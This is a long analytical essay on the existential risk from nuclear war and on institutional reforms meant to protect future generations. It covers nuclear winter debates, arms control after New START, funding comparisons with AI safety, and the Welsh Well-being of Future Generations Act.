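Explosions alone could not kill everyone. An 800-kiloton warhead, a common Russian size, would kill almost everyone within about 2.5 km, an area of roughly 20 square kilometres. 80,000 Hours calculates that destroying all the world's urban land, where only 55% of people live, would take about 175,000 of these warheads. That is 14 times the 12,187 warheads of all sizes that existed in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Radiation seems even less likely to kill everyone, since the most lethal fallout lands fairly close to the explosion.

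Nuclear war could threaten people far from the fighting only through its effect on the climate. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities may send smoke into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where no rain falls to wash it out. The smoke would then stay up for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight, cooling the surface and reducing rainfall.

Researchers commonly model 5 teragrams (Tg), or 5 million tonnes, of soot from a war between India and Pakistan and 150 Tg from one between the United States and Russia. Crop models suggest that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war in South Asia and more than 5 billion after a US–Russian one. 80,000 Hours treats 2 billion deaths as roughly the upper bound for a war in which 100 small warheads hit cities, and its median guess is much lower.

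Some of the harm would last for generations. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia under the 5 Tg and 150 Tg scenarios. Even the regional war would cause thousands of these deaths, because exposure raises a person's risk for life, even after ultraviolet levels return to normal. These deaths would add to the war's toll but have little bearing on the risk of extinction.

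Humanity would die out only if the famine reached almost everyone or the survivors failed to recover. Research by Luisa Rodriguez, cited by 80,000 Hours, suggests that humanity would be fairly likely to survive even if 99.9% of people died, which would leave about eight million. Models tend to show people surviving in much of the southern hemisphere. One paper found that New Zealand would probably still grow enough food for its population.

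Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 paper that modelled the 150 Tg scenario and reached some of the more pessimistic climate results, put the chance that this scenario would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Whether nuclear winter is real therefore makes a large difference to the number of deaths but less to the longtermist ranking.

### Would the smoke rise high enough?

Two groups have modelled a war in which India and Pakistan explode one hundred 15-kiloton weapons, and they disagree about how much it would cool the climate. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues, many of them at universities, found that temperatures would fall by 1–2°C for three to ten years. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, found a fall of 0–0.5°C, mostly near the poles. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*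 (2020), the groups treat the source of the soot differently and expect different kinds of fire.

The university group expects firestorms, in which many fires merge and the rising heat carries smoke into the stratosphere. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018) reports the Los Alamos team's simulations, in which most of the soot stays low enough for the weather to remove it.

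Robock's group objected that the Los Alamos simulations had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a running time. The simulations also left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into clouds, which helps lift smoke. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos scientists ran further simulations with a range of fuel loads. They said their wind speed, 2.4 metres per second, was low enough for a firestorm to form. But they accepted that the effect of clouds, one of the processes most likely to carry soot upwards, needed more work.

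A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, combined a detailed model of individual fires with a global climate model in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. A comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* points out that the group did not estimate how likely firestorms are, and found only that soot could well rise high into the atmosphere if they formed. The result does not fully support either side, but it narrows the disagreement to the fires, which researchers could study without a nuclear war.

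The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. Its committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Many earlier studies had assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of warheads, and some had assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, although it is more likely to use about half. The committee was most uncertain about the fires and their emissions, and about how people and societies would respond. It recommended that different research groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do.

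Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, adds that the studies the committee reviewed largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling, but differ on whether a nuclear war would send that much soot so high. He attributes this disagreement to institutional interests, since weapons laboratories could lose support if nuclear winter made a first strike look suicidal.

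Both sides of the nuclear winter debate have incentives that could bias their work. 80,000 Hours notes that critics fault Robock and Toon for believing that fear of nuclear winter keeps the world safe, and that Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons funded another study that broadly agreed with Robock and Toon. 80,000 Hours guesses that the truth lies between the two groups' views. A United Nations panel should report in 2027, but it will face the same shortage of data on how modern cities burn.

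### An estimate of six in a trillion

Grilo puts the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion (6 × 10⁻¹²), by far the lowest figure in 80,000 Hours' table. The organization's own guess, spread evenly over a century, is one in a million per year, about 170,000 times higher.

He starts with a 1.3% yearly chance that someone explodes a nuclear weapon in war. If that happens, he gives a 4.2% chance that the war puts enough soot into the stratosphere to leave the world short of food, and then a one in a million chance that humanity dies out as a result. Multiplying the three gives a yearly extinction risk of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. He derives a much lower figure, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, from the death tolls of past wars, and takes the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product).

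The one-in-a-million figure is the hardest step to defend. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so one in a million is roughly its chance of dying out in an ordinary year, not in a year of worldwide famine. With Oman's higher figure of 1 in 10,000, the product rises to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or about 1 in 180,000 per century. That is still 18 times lower than 80,000 Hours' guess, which also covers catastrophes short of extinction.

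Taking the geometric mean lowers Grilo's result by a further factor of 93. This is a questionable way to combine estimates when making a decision, because a small chance that the danger is fairly large can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the true risk is one in a million per year and a 99% chance that it is zero. The ordinary average is 1 in 100 million per year, about 1,700 times Grilo's estimate of six in a trillion. Anyone who accepts Grilo's estimate must be almost certain that the models have missed no route to extinction.

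Grilo replies that the difficulty of modeling a war makes the risk more uncertain but not necessarily higher, and that estimates of extreme risks usually fall as people study them. His calculation is a good reason to doubt estimates near 1%, but a much weaker reason to put the risk below one in a billion, since the world has no experience of a large nuclear war.

### Larger arsenals and indirect damage

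Calculations based on today's weapons may also leave out much of the danger. If China expanded its arsenal as fast as the Soviet Union did between 1950 and 1985, and the United States and Russia responded in kind, the world's total could pass 100,000 warheads by 2050, well above the 1986 peak of about 70,000. 80,000 Hours considers such a buildup unlikely. Metaculus forecasters gave about a 10% chance of more than 500,000 warheads by 2075 and a 20% chance of fewer than 50, though only 19 people had answered.

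The tensions that lead states to build nuclear weapons also make war more likely, so a nuclear war this century might well follow a build-up. Estimates based on current arsenals would then understate the damage.

Another reply is that a nuclear war could ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. It could destroy the international cooperation needed to manage other dangers, release biological weapons from secret state programmes, or leave a dictatorship in control of the most advanced AI. If one nuclear war in a hundred permanently ruined humanity's future in one of these ways, the existential risk would be 0.2–0.5% per century, 20 to 50 times 80,000 Hours' figure.

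80,000 Hours doubts that indirect effects add so much, because survivors might be more careful and slower technological progress could give them more time to deal with new threats. It guesses that the indirect effects are no more likely to be existential than the direct ones. Nobody has good evidence either way, so this guess is probably the easiest part of the low estimate to dispute. But a higher estimate would not necessarily favour nuclear work, because a donor who mainly fears biological weapons or an AI dictatorship could fund work on those threats directly.

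### Disarmament and its alternatives

Measures against nuclear war act at different points between a crisis and the end of civilisation.

| Measure | What it would change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer warheads | The size of the worst possible war | Stockpiles have fallen by over 80% since 1986 |
| Treaties | Arms races, and what each side knows about the other | New START capped deployed US and Russian warheads |
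| Abolition | Whether a state could start a nuclear war at short notice | No test among today's nuclear powers |
| Crisis communication | Wars that start by mistake | Near misses that involved false or missing information |
| Limiting escalation | Whether a small nuclear war becomes a large one | Restraint in conventional wars only |
| Food resilience | Deaths from famine afterwards | Models and local case studies |

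#### Cuts, treaties and abolition

Cutting warheads helps most if it removes weapons that leaders would use. The National Academies' largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, about half of the 4,012 that SIPRI estimates states have deployed on missiles and aircraft. Dismantling the roughly 2,400 retired warheads would hardly change that scenario. Cuts to a few hundred warheads per country would make the largest wars impossible, but if Robock and Toon are right, even 100 small weapons could cause famine.

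Extinction seems most plausible with arsenals far larger than today's, so a longtermist might value a lasting cap more than a modest cut. Treaties can provide such a cap, and the information exchanged under them can make each side less likely to arm against an imagined threat. It is hard to tell how much past treaties achieved, because the largest reductions came as the Cold War was ending and both sides had less reason to keep so many weapons.

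Abolition would go further than any other option. In 2017, a large group of states without nuclear weapons adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which rejects nuclear deterrence and calls on every nuclear power to disarm. The nuclear powers have not done so. Even if they did, they would still know how to build the weapons, and a serious crisis could start a race to rearm. Abolition would therefore need inspections that could detect rearmament early and a way to stop it.

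#### Communication and escalation

Better communication could make an accidental war less likely without requiring anyone to give up weapons. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a scientific rocket for a possible American missile. Russia had received notice of the launch, but the message had not reached the operators. One expert told 80,000 Hours that this incident was extremely unlikely to have led to war. A Soviet submarine crew near Cuba may have come closer to starting one in 1962. The submarine was cut off from radio traffic, and its captain thought war might already have begun. He wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but a senior officer on board refused.

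These cases show that missing information can be dangerous, but they do not show how often hotlines and early-warning systems would prevent a war. According to SIPRI, states still keep between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert, which gives leaders little time to correct a mistake. Communication also cannot stop a leader who has decided to attack.

Limiting escalation deserves more attention from longtermists than it gets in public debate. If the main existential danger comes from the largest wars, stopping a nuclear war after ten explosions could remove most of that danger. The best recent evidence comes from a conventional conflict in May 2025, when India attacked Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles and both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. Nobody knows whether countries would show the same restraint after a nuclear explosion. Plans for keeping a nuclear war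 small could also make leaders more willing to start one.

#### Food after a war

Food resilience would help no matter how a nuclear war began. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether "resilient foods" could provide balanced diets after 150 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere. These are foods, such as seaweed, that producers could scale up quickly with little sunlight. The same preparations could help after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. According to the study, much depends on whether industry, energy and trade keep working.

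Other researchers have looked at places that would have to feed themselves. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* studies New Zealand with no imports or exports. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* calculates how many people in the New Zealand city of Palmerston North could live on food grown in and around it. It assumes that yields would fall to about 92% of normal after 5 Tg of soot and 39% after 150 Tg. (Its text gives the two figures in the opposite order, which must be a slip.)

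These studies help planners decide what to grow, but they don't test whether a frightened, disrupted society could grow it. New Zealand is also among the places most likely to survive even without such planning. The benefits of planning for people alive today would be much greater in poor countries that import food. The longtermist case depends on whether preventing mass starvation outside New Zealand would stop a collapse from which survivors could not recover.

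### The deterrence objection

Opponents of disarmament argue that nuclear weapons prevent wars. A state that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to attack, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. 80,000 Hours warns that persuading countries to threaten nuclear retaliation less readily could encourage conventional wars. Franklin Miller, an American defence specialist, has argued for a much larger force than New START allowed, so that the United States could deter Russia and China together.

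The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. If the chance of an attack had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At that same annual risk, an attack over the next century would be more likely than not.

Supporters of disarmament also reply that deterrence depends on leaders receiving accurate information and acting rationally. Matt Korda of SIPRI says this is no longer a safe assumption in nuclear states that are becoming more authoritarian. Ross describes another argument, which some climate scientists call "self-assured destruction". Even if an attacker destroyed all its enemy's weapons, soot from the burning cities could ruin the attacker's own harvests. If so, attacking a nuclear power would be irrational even if it did not have thousands of warheads. This argument is much weaker if Los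 Alamos is right about the soot.

The objection is especially serious for longtermists because Ord's estimate of the risk that great-power wars add is more than ten times his estimate for nuclear war itself. If disarmament increased the risk from great-power wars by a tenth, that would at least cancel the benefit of eliminating all the nuclear risk he estimates. Supporters of disarmament can answer that a careful agreement would improve relations and make such wars less likely. Historical comparisons don't settle the question, which is a reason to start with measures that reduce accidents and leave both sides able to retaliate.

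### Arms control after New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired in February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep respecting its central limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement, but President Trump turned him down. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the US government wants a new kind of arms control that includes China, but that no negotiations are under way with either country.

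The treaty's end makes a rapid build-up possible. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated that the two countries could roughly double their deployed warheads within months by loading spare ones onto existing missiles. Neither had greatly changed its usable stockpile by January 2026, though SIPRI expects both to deploy more in the coming years.

The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still lower than in previous years, but only because Russia and the United States have been dismantling old ones. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the number available for use at about 9,745 in January 2026, some 130 more than a year earlier. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. If China passed 1,000 by 2030, it would still have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now. France has also announced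 an increase.

In May 2026, a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The treaty rests on a bargain in which the nuclear powers move towards disarmament and other states do without nuclear weapons. The failure suggests that disarmament may matter even to people who doubt that it reduces the danger from existing arsenals, because without it more states might acquire nuclear weapons, which would create more ways for a war to start.

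On 19 November, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. They also set no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply.

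Another hopeful sign was that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. Trump said that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and called this "a hard thing" to do. It would be unwise to read much into either, because the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have held formal discussions since 2010 without concrete results.

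Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would require less of governments than disarmament, and it would address the growth that longtermists have most reason to fear. But it would leave China with far fewer weapons than the United States and Russia, so China has little reason to accept one unless they make cuts.

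### What an extra dollar could do

The MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear security in 2023, three years after deciding to leave the field. Annual philanthropic funding fell from around $50 million to around $35 million, and 80,000 Hours puts the current figure at about $30 million. It also says that three of the largest non-governmental organisations in the field have about 70 staff between them.

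Governments spend far more, but not all of it makes war less likely. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has a budget of about $25 billion, of which $19.8 billion goes to modernising weapons. 80,000 Hours guesses that governments worldwide spend $10 billion on reducing nuclear risk. It discounts this to about $1 billion because so much of the money goes to preventing terrorism and the spread of weapons to new states, rather than preventing war between existing nuclear powers.

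Whether an extra dollar spent on nuclear risk is unusually valuable depends on which of these totals one uses. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments to AI safety for 2026 are more than 30 times all philanthropic spending on nuclear risk. A 1% risk from AI would be a hundred times 80,000 Hours' estimate of nuclear risk. But if doubling the money removed the same fraction of each risk, an extra philanthropic dollar would remove only about three times as much risk if spent on AI. Counting the $1 billion of useful government spending on nuclear risk would raise that ratio to nearly a hundred.

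Philanthropic totals are the better guide for work that governments cannot easily fund, such as independent criticism of their own nuclear plans. Private donors can also support unofficial talks when governments are not speaking to each other. Government spending matters more for improving early-warning systems or dismantling weapons, where a few million dollars would add little. Low funding is an opportunity only if someone has a workable plan. The failure of recent diplomacy could mean that donors have neglected the field, or that they have correctly judged progress to be difficult.

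The disagreement over the extinction risk from nuclear war can outweigh all of these considerations. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that AI safety spending buys a risk reduction of 0.001 percentage points per $1 billion. At that rate, eliminating all the nuclear risk that 80,000 Hours estimates for a century would be worth $10 billion of AI safety spending. Using Grilo's estimate of the nuclear risk instead, it would be worth about $59,000.

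80,000 Hours regards existential risk and the harm to people living now as comparable reasons to work on nuclear war. It says that someone who gave much more weight to existential risk would probably choose another problem. The case for a nuclear grant is therefore often strongest for a donor who cares about both and finds a project that could prevent a war or keep it small.

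## Reforming institutions to protect future people

Governments decide how many warheads to keep, which pathogens laboratories may alter and what AI companies may release. Advocates of institutional reform want to change how governments make such decisions in general.

### Why governments neglect the future

William MacAskill, quoted in The Conversation, says politicians have little incentive to think about future people because those people cannot vote, lobby or run for office, and cannot bargain or trade with anyone alive today. Future people usually cannot sue either, though in 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children sue the government on behalf of future generations. *What We Owe the Future* (2026), an essay that shares its title with MacAskill's book, describes that ruling as influential, but adds that legislators still win no votes by making sacrifices for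 people who cannot vote.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill sort the causes of short-termism in government into three groups. The first is ignorance. When Covid-19 appeared, for example, officials may have assumed that it would behave like SARS and MERS instead of forecasting from the new virus's properties. The second is motivation, since people favour themselves, their families and their communities, all of whom are alive now. The third is the rules politicians work under. Elections reward politicians for benefits that voters can see within two to five years. Governments also cannot bind their successors, so voters have reason to distrust a promise that takes decades to keep.

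This diagnosis only partly explains why governments neglect existential risk. An engineered pandemic would also kill people who vote, and Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test suggests that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes even if only their present citizens count. Some of the neglect must therefore come from poor information and poor decisions, which giving future people a representative would not necessarily fix.

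### Four proposed reforms

Research bodies within government would address the ignorance. The US Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. Congress closed it even though 91% of congressional staff had rated its reports "useful" to "very useful" in a 1990 survey, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is closer to what longtermists want. John and MacAskill credit it with making the civil service more receptive to unlikely but enormous dangers. They would let such bodies choose their own topics, and perhaps oblige legislators to read and answer the bodies' reports.

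Posterity impact statements would extend the environmental assessments that many countries already require. Anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish a forecast of those effects. Liability could be "soft", with embarrassment the only penalty for a harmful bill, or "hard", in which case legislators might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A bill introduced in the House of Lords in 2020 would have required British public bodies to assess effects at least 25 years ahead. John and MacAskill want the statements to have no time limit and to give distant effects the same weight as near ones, though opponents could check little of a forecast for the year 2500.

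A futures assembly is a permanent body of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. They never stand for election, so they have no campaign donors to please. A government that ignored them would risk its reputation. Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. This is good evidence that such a body can get a government to act on a divisive subject, but weaker evidence that members would put future people first, since the Irish members were considering laws they would live under themselves.

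The most radical proposal is an upper house of parliament that represents only future generations and must approve every law. Its members, also chosen largely by lot, would receive pensions that depend on how well their decisions turn out decades later. A later house might set those pensions, knowing that its own successors would judge it. John and MacAskill call this idea speculative and say it would need a more future-minded culture than any modern nation has.

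### Ten years of the Welsh law

Wales has gone further than most countries to protect future people. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 set seven national goals, including a healthier, a more prosperous and a more resilient Wales. The Act requires 55 public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, to set objectives that serve these goals, take long-term needs and prevention into account, and report every year (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). Ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner for seven years to advise and monitor these bodies.

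The commissioner's strongest power is a formal "section 20" review. A public body under review has to supply evidence and respond to the recommendations. By law it must take all reasonable steps to follow them, but the current commissioner, Derek Walker, told a committee of the Welsh parliament (the Senedd) that bodies do not have to carry them out. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) counted only two such reviews in the law's first decade, both by Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe. The commissioner's office lists another, "Project Ynni", in its *Section 20 Review* (2026).

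Limited funding is one reason there have been so few reviews. The commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Reviews cost extra, and a change in accounting rules stopped the commissioner from saving up for them. The office also relies on the Welsh Government, one of the bodies it monitors, for its budget.

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee found mixed results. Howe said that the mere threat of a review had sometimes led to action, and several witnesses thought the law had changed how officials talk and plan. But nobody has successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision in court, and few of the nearly 350 citizens the committee engaged with had heard of the law. Audit Wales concluded in 2025 that the law was not driving the system-wide change its makers intended. The committee recommended that the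 next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges.

#### The motorway decision

The best-known decision credited to the law concerns a relief road for the M4 motorway around Newport. In a 2018 report, Howe attacked the plan as a twentieth-century solution. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in June 2019, although the inspector at a public inquiry had found a "compelling case" for building the road. The journalist Fisher calls Howe's intervention a major factor in the decision.

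Howe got the result she wanted, but Drakeford's own reasons suggest she deserves less credit for it, and it is far from clear that the law produced it. According to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019), he objected to the cost, about £1.57 billion in 2019 prices, and to the permanent damage he expected to protected wetlands. The government had declared a climate emergency a few weeks earlier. Smyth's *‘You can’t legislate for a culture change’* quotes his speech to the Welsh parliament, in which he rejected the idea that a development must serve all seven goals equally. He also agreed with the inspector that the government's lawyers, who were defending the road, had represented the law fairly.

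The result may not be permanent either. In October 2026 the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales warned the government not to "take Wales backwards" before a new announcement on the M4.

Even complete success in Newport would not have reduced the risk of extinction. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has chapters on climate, health, culture and the Welsh language, the economy, food and AI. Wales has no control over defence or nuclear weapons. For a longtermist, the law matters mainly as an experiment that larger countries might copy. Smyth notes that Gibraltar appointed a similar commissioner in 2018 and that Scotland announced plans for one in 2021.

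### Stronger offices and weaker ones

Israel gave its Commissioner for Future Generations much more power than Wales did, including the power to delay legislation. The post lasted for one term, from 2001 to 2006. Two academics told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that these powers led to the post's abolition. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and ended the separate office in 2012, when a deputy to the general human rights ombudsman took over its work. John and MacAskill infer from these two cases that institutions with a veto or similar power are still too partisan to survive a change of government. But two cases are very few, and Hungary was reorganising much of its constitution at the time.

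Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members are ordinary MPs, and their main task is to respond to the report on the future that each government produces. The committee can put a subject on the agenda and make ministers explain themselves, but it rarely handles bills and cannot block them. Every large party has members on it, so a new government has little reason to abolish it.

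The United Nations has also chosen a mild reform. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) lists the ideas then under discussion, which included a trusteeship council, a research "Futures Lab", a special envoy and a declaration. Member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It is a statement of principles with no legal force, so its effect depends on whether governments act on it.

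These examples suggest that offices with the power to obstruct a government make enemies, while offices that can only advise are more likely to survive but easier to ignore. John and MacAskill recommend starting with modest reforms that make stronger ones easier to adopt later. Wales will be an early test of this strategy if it gives its commissioner the right to go to court.

### Better decisions, with or without AI

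Longtermists' earlier interest in institutions was more about helping officials judge complicated questions well than about representing future people. Forecasting is the most developed example. In 2011, the US intelligence agencies' research arm started a forecasting tournament, which a team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock won. He found that the best forecasters combine many kinds of information, and that the average of their forecasts is more accurate than even the best individual's. Other methods include prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the Delphi method, where a group answers the same questions over several rounds to work towards agreement.

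80,000 Hours points out that these forecasting methods have worked best on well-defined questions about the near future, and that nobody knows how much they improve decisions inside large institutions. Businesses would also profit from better forecasts, so the limited spread of prediction markets could mean that they are less useful than they sound. US gambling law could also explain it.

AI tools have revived the idea, because they could make forecasts and policy analysis much cheaper. A posterity impact statement that would take a team of civil servants months might take an AI system a day, and a small office like the Welsh one could check the plans of all 55 public bodies. But making advice cheaper does not give ministers a reason to follow it. A government could also use the same tools to win an arms race or watch its critics.

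### A remedy with no extinction probability of its own

Short-sighted government is a risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one by itself. Barrett and Schmidt call good institutions "all-purpose goods" because they help with most large problems, while a corrupt regime is likely to handle every danger badly. The value of reform therefore depends on the total risk from all dangers.

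Suppose a reform cuts every existential risk by 0.1% in relative terms. At Ord's total of 1 in 6, it removes 0.017 percentage points. His estimate for nuclear war is 0.1%, so a programme aimed only at nuclear war would have to remove 17% of that danger to achieve as much. The general rule is

**equivalent cut in one danger = relative cut in all dangers × total risk ÷ risk from that danger**

The table applies it to Ord's estimates and to the tournament's medians for extinction.

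| Estimates | Total risk | Points removed by a 0.1% cut in every risk | Equivalent cut in AI risk | Equivalent cut in engineered pandemic risk | Equivalent cut in nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 16.7% | 0.017 | 0.17% | 0.5% | 17% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.001 | 0.26% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Experts | 6% | 0.006 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The reform removes one-seventeenth as much risk on the superforecasters' estimates as on Ord's. A cut of only 1.4% in nuclear risk would then match it, because the superforecasters attribute a much larger share of total risk to nuclear weapons than Ord does. Broad reform therefore has its greatest advantage over work on dangers that make up a small share of total risk.

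Institutional reform's advantage over AI safety is small and nearly constant, because AI is the largest single danger in every row. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion of AI safety spending would remove 1% of AI risk. At that rate, cutting every danger by 0.1% is worth about $170 million of AI safety spending on Ord's figures and $260 million on the superforecasters'. Ten offices the size of the Welsh one would cost about £160 million over ten years, which is in the same range, so they would have to cut every existential risk in the world by about 0.1% to be as good a use of money as AI safety.

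The Welsh record gives little reason to expect an effect of that size. A reform in one country can also reduce only the share of risk that country controls. A government that controlled a tenth of every risk would have to cut its share by 1% to cut the world's risk by 0.1%. This favours reform in the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and leading AI companies, over reform in small countries, where it may be easier.

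A donor could still do more good by funding a reform campaign than by funding AI safety, because governments would pay for most of the reform. If success is worth $200 million of AI safety spending, a $5 million campaign needs only a 2.5% chance of success to break even. Both the 0.1% and the chance of success are guesses. 80,000 Hours advises people to work directly on a problem if they can and if they think it is much more urgent than the rest. By Ord's figures, AI is such a problem, and rules for AI companies would address it more directly than a futures assembly would.

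#### Institutions or individuals

Barrett and Schmidt argue that longtermism is more convincing as a principle for institutions than for individuals. A donor may have only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe, and many people think it fanatical to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. The US government, with about $6 trillion of spending in its 2022 budget, has a much larger chance of preventing a catastrophe. People also expect legislators, unlike private citizens, to set aside loyalty to friends and family.

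Governments can use the argument to choose their aims, but it is less useful to a donor who wants to influence them. Barrett and Schmidt concede that someone trying to reform an institution is still an individual, whose chance of success may be small.

### Slow, uncertain and easy to undo

Institutional change takes time. Welsh ministers planned a 20-year programme, and its results after ten years are mixed. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a reform that needs two decades will come too late to reduce the AI risk, which makes up most of Ord's total. His other risks add up to about 9%, so cutting them by 0.1% removes about 0.009 percentage points, roughly half the original figure. Advocates can choose faster reforms, such as a new agency for pandemic preparedness. But the more specific a reform is, the fewer risks it reduces and the more it belongs to the case for biosecurity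 or AI safety.

Measuring the benefits is at least as hard. Wales has 50 national indicators, yet its Auditor General told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that judging the law's value for money would be difficult, perhaps impossible. Several witnesses doubted that anyone could show which decisions the law had caused. AI safety researchers have this problem too, but they can at least count how often a model misbehaves before and after a change, while an office for future generations has no comparable test.

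The histories of Israel, Hungary and the Office of Technology Assessment show how easily a later government can undo a reform. Barrett and Schmidt reply that institutions are often remarkably durable. The US Constitution still constrains decisions more than two centuries after its adoption, and former colonies still struggle with institutions their colonisers left behind. Durability depends on the kind of institution. A legislature can abolish an office with an ordinary vote, but a constitutional rule is hard to remove even after people come to regret it, so longtermists who seek permanent reforms also risk locking in their mistakes.

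### Who speaks for people who do not yet exist?

Nobody can ask future people what they want, which leaves much room for disagreement about how to protect them. In the M4 dispute, the inspector and Drakeford both considered the future, but the inspector expected new habitats to leave the wetlands larger and healthier in the medium term, while Drakeford expected permanent harm. A commissioner who claims to represent later generations may in practice represent one side of a present disagreement.

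Longtermists can answer that some interests are easy to predict. Later generations will almost certainly want to avoid plagues, nuclear war and tyranny, even if their views on motorways are hard to predict. This argument supports a narrow mandate to prevent irreversible disasters better than it supports the broad mandate Wales chose, which covers economic and cultural policy.

Present citizens might reasonably object to an upper house that could veto laws they had voted for. Defenders of such a house can appeal to the principle that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Barrett and Schmidt describe two difficulties with applying this principle to future people. One is that today's decisions change which people are later born, so it is hard to say that a policy made a particular future person worse off. The other is the philosopher Ludvig Beckman's argument that present governments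 do not rule over future people, because future people will be able to repeal today's laws. His argument is strong for taxes and planning rules but weak for existential catastrophe, which nobody could reverse.

Today's voters may also want more protection for the future than they get. Barrett and Schmidt cite surveys in which most lawyers and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. An advisory assembly could turn this support into specific proposals without taking power from anyone. It is easier to justify democratically than a legislative chamber with a veto, though its advice might have no effect.

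Another argument is that existential risk is an emergency that permits governments to act without the usual consent. Barrett and Schmidt warn that a permanent state of emergency would invite abuse of power and could itself lead to lasting tyranny.

### Protection against lasting bad government

That danger gives institutional reform a purpose that the other three causes mostly lack. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that life-extending technology might increase the risk of a permanent dictatorship, since dictators would no longer die of old age. They also argue that if a technology ever fixes a society's values permanently, a great deal depends on how good its institutions are at that moment.

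The superforecasters' total of 1% covers only extinction, so it leaves out this danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a permanent dictatorship this century is also 1%, and that stronger courts and elections would cut that chance by a hundredth. That removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, ten times as much as a 0.1% relative cut in the 1% extinction risk. If life under the dictatorship were half as valuable as in a free future, the reform would still be worth five times as much as the cut in extinction risk. On these assumptions, most of the benefit of institutional reform comes from preventing dictatorship rather than extinction.

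Independent courts, fair elections and limits on who controls military AI seem more relevant to stopping a coup than some of the reforms longtermists have designed, such as a research office or a posterity impact statement, which would do little to stop one. Promoting these safeguards overlaps with existing work on extreme power concentration. Many people already defend them for the sake of citizens alive today, so this part of the cause is less neglected.

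The little evidence available suggests that protecting democracy doesn't conflict with protecting the future, although it could in principle, since elections are one reason politicians focus on the short term. Barrett and Schmidt know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found that democracies tend to do better. Wealth may explain part of the difference, since most rich countries are democracies. Authoritarian governments have a poor record on the environment even though they don't face the same electoral pressure.

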